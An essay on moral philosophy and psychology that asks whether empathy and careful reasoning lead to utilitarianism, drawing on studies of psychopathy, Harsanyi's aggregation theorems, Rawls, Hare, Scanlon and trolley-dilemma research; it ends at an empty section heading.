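All the students could see that the shocks hurt Elaine. When she seemed different from them, most helped if they would otherwise have to watch, but few did if they could walk away. This is what we would expect if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort, like Nora taking off the helmet. The students who thought Elaine was like them usually helped either way, so their concern seems to have been for her. Each group had only 11 people, but the experiment suggests that distress at someone's pain and concern for that person are different motives.

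### Psychopathy and sadism

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and little remorse, are an obvious test of Pearce's view. He accepts that they often predict other people very well and know that their victims suffer, but he thinks they don't fully grasp what the suffering is like.

Meffert and colleagues compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other men in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013). The men lay in a brain scanner and watched films of one hand touching another, for example by stroking or hitting it. The researchers also touched the men's own hands in similar ways, to find which brain areas responded to the experience itself. When the men simply watched the films, these areas were less active in the offenders than in the others. When the researchers told the men to try to feel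 what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller.

The offenders could apparently respond to other people's feelings but usually didn't. This is some evidence against the view that callous people can't understand what others feel. However, activity in these brain areas doesn't prove that the offenders shared the feeling, and the study didn't test whether they became kinder.

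Decety and colleagues (2013) got a less encouraging result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine each one happening to themselves or to someone else. The brains of the 37 prisoners with the highest psychopathy scores responded normally when they imagined their own pain, but areas involved in emotion responded abnormally when they imagined another person's. The most callous of these men also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, an area associated with reward. They may have enjoyed the thought, but the area also responds to other things.

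These men knew what pain was like and could follow an instruction to imagine it in someone else. Pearce can still say that they imagined it badly. To test his claim, researchers would need to measure how accurately a person imagines another's pain without relying on how much that person cares. Otherwise, anyone who remained indifferent would automatically count as not having understood.

Sadists are a harder case because they need to understand that their victims are in pain. A torturer who thought his victim felt nothing would have no reason to go on. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus let people blast an opponent with unpleasant noise and told them the opponent wouldn't retaliate. Those who scored high for sadism were willing to hurt the opponent even when they had to do a boring task to earn each blast.

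Pearce answers on HedWeb that anyone who finds another's panic enjoyable has misrepresented it, because the brain's own opioids have added pleasure to their picture of it. But a sadist needn't think the panic is pleasant, since he enjoys the fact that it is horrible for someone else. In a milder way, a football fan may enjoy the misery of the other team's supporters without thinking it is pleasant for them.

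If fully grasping panic meant being in a panic oneself, the sadist probably couldn't enjoy his victim's panic at that moment. But panic would also stop him enjoying things unrelated to the victim, such as a meal. Afterwards, he might remember the experience accurately and use that knowledge to torture more skilfully.

Pearce's favourite example of what full understanding would do is mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. He says such people couldn't run a slaughterhouse, but he offers no evidence for this. Research on whether they have more empathy than others is mixed. Banissy and Ward reported in 2007 that ten of them scored higher than other people on one measure of emotional empathy, but a later study by Baron-Cohen and colleagues did not find higher empathy.

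### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy, or sharing other people's feelings, is a poor guide to helping them. He compares it to a spotlight because it draws attention to one person and away from everyone else.

One of his examples is another experiment by Batson's group, about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She is waiting for treatment that would make her more comfortable, and people could move her to the front of the list, ahead of children who needed it more. Feeling for Sheri made people less fair to the other children. Nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those told to stay objective.

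People also tend to empathize more with members of their own group. Bloom describes a study in which football fans watched another man receive a painful shock. Brain areas linked to pain responded more strongly when the fans believed he supported their team than when they believed he supported a rival.

Bloom favours compassion, by which he means caring about people and wanting them to do well without feeling what they feel. For example, a parent whose child is terrified of a dog can comfort the child better without becoming terrified too. If Bloom is right, people can want to stop another's pain without sharing it. Batson's first experiment suggests that sharing the pain isn't always enough to make them want to stop it.

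Pearce agrees that human empathy is biased and erratic, and thinks a superintelligence would avoid this by sharing every viewpoint at once. Such a mind wouldn't overlook the other children on Sheri's list. But it would still have to compare their needs with hers, and people don't seem to do this well when they rely on their feelings. Bloom describes a study in which people offered about as much money for a drug to save one child as for one to save eight. When the researchers added the single child's name and picture, people offered more for the one than for the eight. The participants could have corrected this by counting the children, whether or not they felt anything for them.

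## Does equal concern for everyone lead to maximising total welfare?

Counting the children is enough when they all need the same thing, but not when some people would gain more than others. Suppose a clinic can afford only one of two treatment programmes for its three patients, Priya, Tom and Lena. The even programme would give each patient a welfare of 10. The uneven programme would give Priya 40 but leave Tom and Lena with 1 each. Their doctor cares about all three equally, whether because reason requires it or because of how her parents raised her.

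According to step 4, she should choose the programme with the larger total. But there are other ways to combine the patients' welfare:

| Rule | Even programme (10, 10, 10) | Uneven programme (40, 1, 1) | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare | 30 | 42 | Uneven |
| Add up the square roots of welfare | About 9.5 | About 8.3 | Even |
| Compare the worst off | 10 | 1 | Even |

The square-root rule gives extra weight to people who are badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Raising one person's welfare by 3, from 1 to 4, adds as much to the score as raising another's by 5, from 4 to 9. The worst-off rule compares the lowest welfare in each programme and, if those are equal, the next lowest.

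All three rules are impartial, since the scores would stay the same if the patients swapped places. Under all three, it is also an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. The doctor can agree with Sidgwick that no patient's good is more important than another's and still choose the even programme. Adding up welfare therefore needs a further argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill, Sidgwick and R. M. Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that welfare should be added up.

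### The sympathetic spectator

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith explained moral judgment by sympathy. Hume noticed that we sympathize most with people close to us but correct for this when we judge character. We may feel more affection for our own hard-working servant than for Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't conclude that the servant has the more admirable character. Smith thought we judge conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about it.

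Smith's spectator cares about what people deserve as well as about total welfare. One of Smith's examples is an army that executes a sentinel for falling asleep on watch. Smith accepted that the army's safety might require this, but he thought spectators would pity the sentinel in a way they wouldn't pity a murderer.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a version of the spectator that does lead to utilitarianism. This spectator knows all the facts, imagines being each person in turn, and feels everyone's desires as strongly as they do. He then treats all these desires as his own and satisfies as many as he can, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Pearce's superintelligence, which would share every viewpoint at once, is similar. For such a mind, the uneven programme is like a life with one great pleasure and two small ones, totalling 42.

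But nobody will have all three patients' experiences. Rawls suggested that a benevolent person should instead imagine being about to split into several people, each with a separate life. Someone about to become Priya, Tom and Lena might well want to make sure that none of the three lives was bad. Similarly, a father who loves his three children equally wants each of them to do well, but that doesn't determine what he should do when he can't help them all.

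### Smart's appeal to benevolence

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher, defended utilitarianism without moral realism. He thought that moral principles express attitudes and that nobody can prove them. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he addressed readers who already had an attitude he called generalized benevolence, a wish for the happiness of all mankind or perhaps of all sentient beings. He hoped that once they thought clearly, they would see that it is a kind of superstition to follow a moral rule when breaking it would prevent misery.

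Smart's argument avoids the problem of getting from "pleasure feels good" to "pleasure is good", because his readers need only want people to be happy. But as Smart knew, it has no force for someone who doesn't share that attitude. It also doesn't show that we should add up people's happiness. A doctor who wants all three patients to be happy may still prefer the even programme after careful thought, and if moral principles only express attitudes, she hasn't overlooked any fact.

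### Hare's argument from the word "ought"

Hare tried to reach utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an early example. A man could have his debtor put in prison, but he owes money himself. If he says he ought to imprison the debtor, he must also accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to want. Even if he had no debts, he would have to accept being imprisoned if he were in the debtor's position.

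The full argument, from *Moral Thinking* (1981), goes roughly like this:

1. To say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation of the same kind, whoever occupies each position.
2. The speaker must therefore consider being in each position, with the preferences of the person who is in it.
3. To think of that person as "me" is to give their preferences the same weight as one's own.
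4. The speaker now has a single set of competing preferences, and can rationally prescribe only what satisfies them best overall.

Suppose the strength of each patient's preference equals the welfare they stand to gain or lose. Priya then prefers the uneven programme with a strength of 30, while Tom and Lena each prefer the even one with a strength of 9. Hare's argument supports the uneven programme because 30 is more than Tom and Lena's combined 18.

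Point 3 is the most disputed. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal, 2019) discusses it under the name "conditional reflection", and draws on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's account of the argument. Hare said that Gibbard "gets me right". On this view, if you fully understand what Napoleon wanted at Waterloo, you must give some weight to his winning in the imagined case in which you are Napoleon. Hare thought this was part of the meaning of "I". But a man may know that he would desperately want to borrow money if he became addicted to gambling, and yet want his friends to refuse him if that happened. Hare could reply that the gambler's other preferences outweigh his desire to borrow. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the man contradicts himself if he gives that desire no weight at all.

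Point 4 has the same weakness as Rawls's spectator because it treats different people's preferences as though they belonged to one person, who can follow the stronger ones. Someone who imagines living each patient's life separately could reasonably pay most attention to the worst life.

Hare's conclusion also differs from classical utilitarianism because it is about satisfying preferences rather than producing pleasure. Hare was inclined to count all preferences, including the pharaoh Cheops's wish for a grand funeral he would never see. He also accepted that people can escape the argument by refusing to make moral judgments. Daskal defends a more limited version of the argument, which he says doesn't establish utilitarianism on its own.

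### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi gave two main arguments for adding up people's welfare, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace to papers he published in 1953 and 1955. Both concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving home without an umbrella, for example, might be a prospect with equal chances of getting wet and staying dry.

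Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It assigns each outcome a number, called a utility. To evaluate a prospect, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to illustrate how to find the utilities. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we set their utilities at 1 and 0. If an apple is as good for her as a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.6.

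The impartial observer theorem has three main conditions:

- One prospect is better than another exactly when an impartial observer would prefer it while having an equal chance of taking anyone's place.
- The observer is rational, in the sense of obeying expected utility theory.
- The observer is sympathetic, which means that if she were certain to take Priya's place, with Priya's tastes and other traits, she would prefer whatever was better for Priya.

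With *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them. She therefore ranks outcomes by

(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where vᵢ is her utility for being person *i* in that outcome. If utility is the same as welfare, the uneven programme is worth (40 + 1 + 1)/3 = 14 to her and the even one is worth 10, so she chooses the uneven one.

Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be, but he didn't allow them to use probabilities. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they would be choosing the terms of their whole lives and couldn't choose again. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider his grounds for excluding probabilities spurious. But the theorem allows Harsanyi's observer to be cautious too. If her utility for each life is the square root of its welfare, her expected utility is about 3.2 for the even programme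 and 2.8 for the uneven one.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other theorem doesn't need an imaginary observer. Greaves states it for a fixed group of people in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In the conditions below, *p* and *q* are any two prospects, ≽ means "is at least as good as", and ≻ means "is better than".

1. **Each person's good obeys expected utility theory.** For each person *i*, there is a utility function uᵢ such that p ≽ᵢ q (*p* is at least as good as *q* for person *i*) exactly when *p* has at least as high an expected uᵢ.
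2. **Overall goodness obeys expected utility theory.** There is a utility function W such that p ≽ q exactly when *p* has at least as high an expected W.
3. **Ex ante Pareto.** If p ≽ᵢ q for every person *i*, then p ≽ q. If, in addition, p ≻ⱼ q for some person *j*, then p ≻ q.

The third condition implies that if everyone's prospects are at least as good under one plan as under another, nobody can call the plan worse for the sake of the nation or some other abstract cause. The conclusion is that we can choose W so that

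W = Σ aᵢuᵢ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where every weight aᵢ is greater than zero.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why this holds by adding a second person, Bob. He also likes bananas most and coconuts least, and his utility for a strawberry is 0.8. Write W(x, y) for the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is x and Bob's is y. We can set W(0, 0), where both get coconuts, at 0. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

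| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry |

Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. The two gambles are therefore equally good for each of them and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall. Since overall goodness obeys expected utility theory,

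½W(0.6, 0.8) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(0.6, 0) + ½W(0, 0.8)

and so W(0.6, 0.8) = W(0.6, 0) + W(0, 0.8).

The total value is thus the value of Ann's fruit plus the value of Bob's. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana, so if Bob has a coconut either way, W(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning for Bob, W(0, 0.8) = 0.8 × W(0, 1). If we call W(1, 0) a₁ and W(0, 1) a₂, the total is the weighted sum 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂.

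Someone who values equality is also likely to object to the comparison of the two gambles. "Together" guarantees that Ann and Bob will both do well or both do badly, whereas "apart" guarantees that one will do well while the other gets a coconut. Many people would prefer "together" for that reason, though each person's chances are the same in both gambles. Greaves accepts that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that someone who departs only slightly from Pareto is still led to something close to a weighted sum.

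Expected utility theory conflicts with some intuitions too. Gibbard (2007) discusses an example by Richard Zeckhauser in which you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered pistol. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove a single bullet and empty the gun. According to the theory, they should pay more. Playing with four bullets carries the same risk as playing once with three and then, if you survive, again with two. Removing one of the four is like removing both bullets in the second game, and you would surely pay more to empty a gun with two bullets than a gun with one. Gibbard accepts the theory because he thinks abandoning it would mean giving up even stronger intuitions, but he acknowledges that experts disagree.

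### Where equal weights come from

The theorem would allow the doctor to count Priya ten times as much as Tom. It doesn't specify the weights because utility scales have no natural unit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 100 and divide her weight by 100, the weighted total stays the same.

We can give people equal weight only if we can compare their welfare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes a similar point, that equal weights require the size of the units to be meaningful. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If swapping Priya's and Tom's welfare levels never makes an outcome better or worse, the same utility function must apply to both of them, with the same weight.

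The equality in utilitarianism therefore comes from step 3, while Harsanyi's conditions provide the reason for adding up welfare. His theorem helps step 4 considerably, because it replaces an unsupported assumption about adding with conditions that people can examine separately.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had shown only how to add up utilities, which might not measure welfare. Sen wrote that the result "asserts a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015). The economist John Weymark later set out the objection formally. Utilities show how good gambles are for someone. If Priya's utility is the square root of her welfare, Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum of square roots and favours the even programme.

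To reach a sum of welfare, we also need Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Suppose Tom has a welfare of 10 and can toss a coin to get either 20 or 0 instead. The hypothesis implies that the toss is neither better nor worse for him than keeping his 10. Many people would think Tom had good reason to refuse, even if he knew exactly what lives at 0, 10 and 20 were like.

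Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, there must be one correct attitude to gambling with welfare, the same for everybody, and being neutral about risk seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This modestly supports the hypothesis, but someone who thinks Tom can reasonably refuse the toss can fairly reply that being less arbitrary doesn't make an attitude correct.

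Harsanyi thought Sen was a disguised utilitarian, who would maximize a sum of utilities but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves gives a better version of this reply. She points out that a cube "twice as big" as another could have twice the width, twice the area on each face or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. She tentatively argues that calling one gain in welfare twice as large as another used to be vague in the same way. If so, Harsanyi made the idea of welfare more precise by measuring it with gambles, and there was no other definite quantity that he could have mismeasured.

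If Greaves is right, the doctor can't take the numbers 40, 10 and 1 for granted. Someone has to explain why the difference between 10 and 40 is thirty times the difference between 0 and 1. If the numbers reflect how good various gambles are, then refusing Tom's coin toss shows that we gave his possible lives the wrong numbers.

This defence fits less well with the argument of Jonatas Müller and other hedonists. If people can feel how much pleasure they have, as some hedonists believe, amounts of pleasure don't depend on gambles. Greaves accepts that Sen's objection would succeed if welfare already had a definite scale of that kind. A hedonist who believes in such a scale therefore needs another reason to add pleasures instead of their square roots.

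### What the square-root rule gives up

A prioritarian who believes in a definite scale of welfare can apply the square-root rule to risky choices in several ways. One is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, then take the expected value of that total. Suppose the clinic has another treatment that will either raise all three patients to 10 or leave them all at 0, with equal chances. A safe alternative would bring each of them to 4.

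The risky treatment gives each patient an expected welfare of 5, compared with 4 for the safe treatment. If expected welfare is the right measure of how good a prospect is for someone, all three patients have better prospects with the risky treatment. But its score is ½ × 3√10, about 4.7, while the safe treatment scores 3√4 = 6. So the doctor would choose the treatment that gives every patient worse prospects, which violates ex ante Pareto.

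She could instead take the square root of each patient's expected welfare and add up the results. This respects ex ante Pareto but violates expected utility theory. Suppose she can cure either Tom or Lena, and the one she cures will have a welfare of 16 while the other has 0. Both outcomes score √16 + √0 = 4. If she tosses a coin, each patient has an expected welfare of 8, and the score rises to 2√8, about 5.7. According to expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both of them. But tossing the coin seems fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue against applying the theory to society as a whole.

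The rule breaks none of Harsanyi's conditions if a prospect's value for each patient also depends on the expected square root of welfare. The safe treatment is then better for each of them, since √4 = 2 is more than ½√10 ≈ 1.6. Sen's objection relies on this possibility. But prioritarians usually claim that helping the badly off is more important even when it doesn't do them more good.

Harsanyi also used a theorem by Marcus Fleming that doesn't involve risk. Its main condition is that if a change affects only Priya and Tom, whether it is an improvement doesn't depend on how well off Lena is. Together with some technical conditions, this also implies that we should add up a number for each person. But both utilitarianism and the square-root rule meet this condition, so the theorem supports adding without showing that we should add welfare itself.

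### Does adding treat many people as one?

Rawls's most famous charge against utilitarianism is that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought utilitarians had wrongly extended a principle for choices within one life to a whole society. A woman may sensibly put up with painful physiotherapy because she will be able to walk afterwards. But in the uneven programme, Tom and Lena each lose 9 compared with the even one, and Priya gets the benefit.

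The charge fits his sympathetic spectator well, and Hare's argument almost as well. It fits the aggregation theorem less well, because Harsanyi starts with a separate ranking for each person and never imagines one person having everyone's experiences. A utilitarian can think that Tom, Lena and Priya each matter for their own sake and still need some way to choose between them. Every impartial rule also imposes losses on some people for others' benefit. For example, the even programme leaves Priya 30 worse off and doesn't compensate her either.

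Rawls could reply that Priya's complaint is weaker because she would still be as well off as anyone else. This is a reasonable view about fairness, but it depends on giving priority to the badly off, not just on the fact that people are separate.

Utilitarians also warn that such numbers are misleading, because people are used to thinking about incomes. An extra £1,000 normally does much more good for someone poor than for someone rich, so utilitarians usually favour sharing money fairly evenly. A welfare of 40 already takes this difference into account, so Priya's extra 30 must be something like freedom from years of illness, not another luxury. The uneven programme looks better when we imagine it this way, though Tom and Lena may still find it unfair.

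Gibbard considers whether Rawls's ideas might lead back to utilitarianism. Rawls thought impartial benevolence was a weak motive and that people care more about fair reciprocity, or following arrangements they would have agreed to beforehand. Gibbard adapts an example by Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton about canoes that capsize in rapids. Two fathers have two children each. One father will be on the bank, able to save either one of his own children or both of the other man's. Neither knows beforehand which of them this will be.

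If they agree to save their own children first, each has a 50% chance of losing both of his children. If they agree to save as many children as possible, each has a 50% chance of losing one. They should choose the second agreement, which a utilitarian would also recommend. Gibbard points out that the father on the bank might not be able to bring himself to keep that agreement, and that people may have reason to avoid agreements they can't expect each other to keep.

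The example is good evidence that people who favour their own children can benefit from impartial rules, but it doesn't help us choose between those rules. The second agreement is also better under the square-root rule and the worst-off rule, because one father losing one child is better than one father losing two.

### Justifying an act to each person

T. M. Scanlon developed an alternative in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare one person's objection with another's instead of adding up the objections on each side.

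This doesn't automatically favour the even programme, because Priya can object to losing 30 and Tom can object to being left with 1. Whose objection is stronger depends on whether the size of a loss matters more than how badly off someone ends up.

Scanlon's view differs more clearly from utilitarianism when many people would each gain a little. He imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones in a television transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Suppose waiting would lower Jones's welfare from 100 to 0, and interrupting the match would lower each of a million viewers' welfare from 50 to 49.999. The viewers' losses add up to 1,000, so a utilitarian who considered only these effects would leave Jones there. The square-root rule gives the same answer, because Jones's loss counts for 10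 and the viewers' losses together count for about 71. Scanlon would rescue Jones, because no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his.

Gibbard would reply that Jones would have agreed to wait if asked before he knew who would have the accident. With a one in a million chance of losing 100, his expected loss would have been 0.0001, less than the 0.001 he stood to gain by watching the match. A review of *Reconciling Our Aims* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that Gibbard starts from Scanlon's contractualism and takes it in a very un-Scanlonian direction.

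People accept small risks of serious injury for modest pleasures, as when they drive to the cinema. But Jones can answer that he is already in pain, not just at risk of it, and that his colleagues know how to stop it. This is another version of the dispute over ex ante Pareto, which is about whether someone's good prospects beforehand can justify what happens to them in the end.

Scanlon's approach has trouble when the individual losses are equal. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five others, each of the six has the same objection to drowning. Scanlon suggested that if the crew ignored the extra swimmers, those swimmers could complain that their lives had made no difference to the decision. This seems right, but it lets numbers matter in a way his method was supposed to avoid. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon still finds it appealing to base morality on whether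 we can justify our actions to others, but says that developing this idea into a specific moral theory may well have been a mistake.

### Does suffering count for more?

Some people accept that we should add but deny that happiness can make up for suffering so easily. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, whereas there is no similar call to make a happy person happier. On a moderate version of this view, suffering has a larger weight, k:

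W = total happiness − k × total suffering

Suppose an outdoor concert gives 100 neighbours 2 units of pleasure each and a man with a migraine 100 units of pain. Classical utilitarianism gives pleasure and pain equal weight, so the concert is worth 200 − 100 = 100. If pain counts three times as much as pleasure, the concert is worth 200 − 300 = −100. On the most extreme version of this weighting, no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering.

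Smart's brother Ninian objected in 1958 that if only suffering counted, a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly ought to do it. This is a serious problem for the extreme version. The moderate version implies this only if suffering, once given its extra weight, exceeds happiness, and classical utilitarianism would imply something similar in a world with more suffering than happiness.

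A utilitarian can also say that the extra weight counts the badness of suffering twice. An hour of agony may well be far worse than an hour at a concert is good, but the number for the agony should already reflect that. One way to set the number is to ask what trade-offs would be good for a single person. Suppose that for the man with the migraine, fifty concerts would exactly make up for one migraine, so a migraine and a hundred concerts would leave him better off overall. With k = 3, the doctor would have to judge that trade bad, even though it is good for the man and harms nobody. The extra weight therefore violates the Pareto condition even when there is no risk.

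People who give priority to suffering can answer that we judge such bargains badly when we aren't in pain. Someone being tortured might give up any number of future concerts to make the pain stop. That is evidence that we underestimate agony, but a person in agony may also be bad at imagining how much they would enjoy the music.

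## Do emotion and reasoning move people towards utilitarian judgments?

If feelings show people what is good, and accurate reasoning leads from there to utilitarianism, then people who feel more for others should be more utilitarian, and so should people who reason better. Psychologists have tested both predictions. The argument could still be correct if both predictions were false, since even the best human reasoners make mistakes, but it would be harder to believe.

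Most of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which you must decide whether to kill one person to save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. If nothing else is at stake, a utilitarian will divert the trolley and push the stranger, because one death is better than five.

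People tend to judge the two cases differently. *Universals and variations in moral decisions* (Awad et al., 2020) surveyed 70,000 people in 42 countries. About four in five approved of diverting the trolley, but only about half approved of pushing the stranger. Bago et al. (2022) tested several versions of the dilemma on more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. In every cultural region, people were less willing to kill someone with their own physical force than by pressing a switch.

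### Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the difference to two competing processes. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a quick emotional reaction against it, while slower reasoning compares five deaths with one. When someone says yes, the reasoning has overridden the reaction. In the switch case the reaction is weak, so the reasoning usually determines the answer.

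The theory began with brain scans. In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues compared "personal" dilemmas, in which you harm someone directly, with "impersonal" ones like the switch case. Areas involved in emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. In 2004 they reported that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for deliberate reasoning, was more active when people gave the utilitarian answer to a difficult personal dilemma.

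Scans can't show whether the emotion causes the answer or follows from it, so in 2008 Greene's group tried to interfere with the reasoning. They had 82 students watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits while answering. This slowed the utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second but not the others, as the theory predicts. However, the students gave just as many utilitarian answers as they did without this task.

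Greene and Peter Singer have both used the theory to defend utilitarianism, arguing that we should trust careful reasoning over an immediate emotional reaction. But the theory fits badly with the claim that emotion and reason both lead to utilitarianism. According to that claim, reasoning builds on what we learn from our feelings, whereas in Greene's account of the footbridge case, reasoning has to overcome the strongest feeling.

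### Patients who feel less

Studying people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the injury that left Elliot intelligent but unable to run his life, can test whether emotion causes the answers. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six people who had this damage on both sides of the brain with 12 healthy people and 12 who had brain damage elsewhere. The six had generally normal intelligence, but a psychologist who didn't know what the study was testing rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

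Everyone answered 50 questions. Eighteen had nothing to do with morality, 11 were impersonal dilemmas and 21 were personal ones. The three groups gave similar answers to the first two kinds. They also agreed about eight of the personal dilemmas. For example, all the patients rejected abandoning your baby because caring for it is a burden. The groups differed on the other 13, in which a repugnant act would save lives. In one of these, you can save a group of people only by smothering your baby.

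In these 13 dilemmas, the patients' odds of approving the act were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. If a healthy person had a 25% chance of approving, for example, a patient would have a 61% chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six patients, but it went in the same direction in all 13 dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* also lists several later studies that found the same tendency in people with frontal damage or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

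Studies of people without this damage support the same conclusion. A review, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, reports that healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm. In *Contrasting two models of utilitarian reasoning*, a study of 275 healthy older adults, more emotional people made slightly fewer utilitarian judgments. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with damage to the hippocampus sweated more than healthy people during the dilemmas and approved of fewer sacrifices.

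So people with weaker emotional reactions give more utilitarian answers, which seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Its defenders can reply that people are supposed to use feelings to learn what is good, not to judge each case. The six patients were adults when their brains were damaged, so they could already have learned from ordinary feelings that death and suffering are bad. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, including one in favour of saving more people.

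The effect of emotion also depends on whom the feeling is for. Horror at pushing the stranger draws attention to one victim and away from the five workers, much like the empathy that Bloom criticizes as a spotlight. Equal concern for all six people might make someone more willing to push.

The patients don't seem to have become utilitarians either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers unusually often, even though accepting would leave both players better off. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Another review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, describes evidence that the patients also neglect intentions, judging a failed attempt to harm someone mainly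 by its harmless result. A utilitarian would usually want to discourage attempted murder, because the next attempt might succeed.

### Do these answers express concern for the greater good?

A person may agree to push the stranger because they care about the five workers, or because killing someone doesn't bother them much. Bartels and Pizarro raised this problem in *The mismeasure of morals* (2011). They gave 208 students sacrificial dilemmas and personality questionnaires. The students who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathic traits, Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people) and the belief that life is meaningless.

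Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, followed this up with four online studies of Americans. They mostly report correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means two scores don't tend to rise or fall together. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other.

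In the first study, of 194 people, those who approved of more sacrifices scored higher for psychopathic traits (r = .29, or about 8% of the variation). They were also more tolerant of executives who padded their expenses (r = .25), even though padding expenses doesn't serve the greater good. In the second study, of 283 people, those who approved of more sacrifices were slightly more likely to agree that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interests (r = .16). They also said they would give slightly less of a $100 bonus to a charity for people in poor countries (r = −.12), but this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits.

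The last two studies asked directly about utilitarian views. Among 190 people, approving of sacrifices was unrelated to thinking that the rich should help the poor abroad or that we should give things up for future generations. The researchers then wrote new dilemmas in which the more impartial choice would clearly do more good, such as saving several children abroad instead of one at home. Among 232 people, answers to these dilemmas were unrelated to answers about pushing and killing (r = −.04).

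*Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that ordinary people become more willing to sacrifice someone when they themselves would benefit, and that their answers depend on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers. A utilitarian would ignore these differences unless they affected the results.

The correlations with psychopathic traits are too weak to imply that most people who would push the stranger are callous, and there was no such correlation in the third study. The evidence about charity is also mixed. In the fourth study, participants could donate up to $1 of real money, and the amount they gave was not significantly related to their answers to either set of dilemmas. But these studies do show that we can infer little about whether someone cares equally about everyone from their view about pushing a man off a bridge.

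### Caring about everyone and being willing to harm

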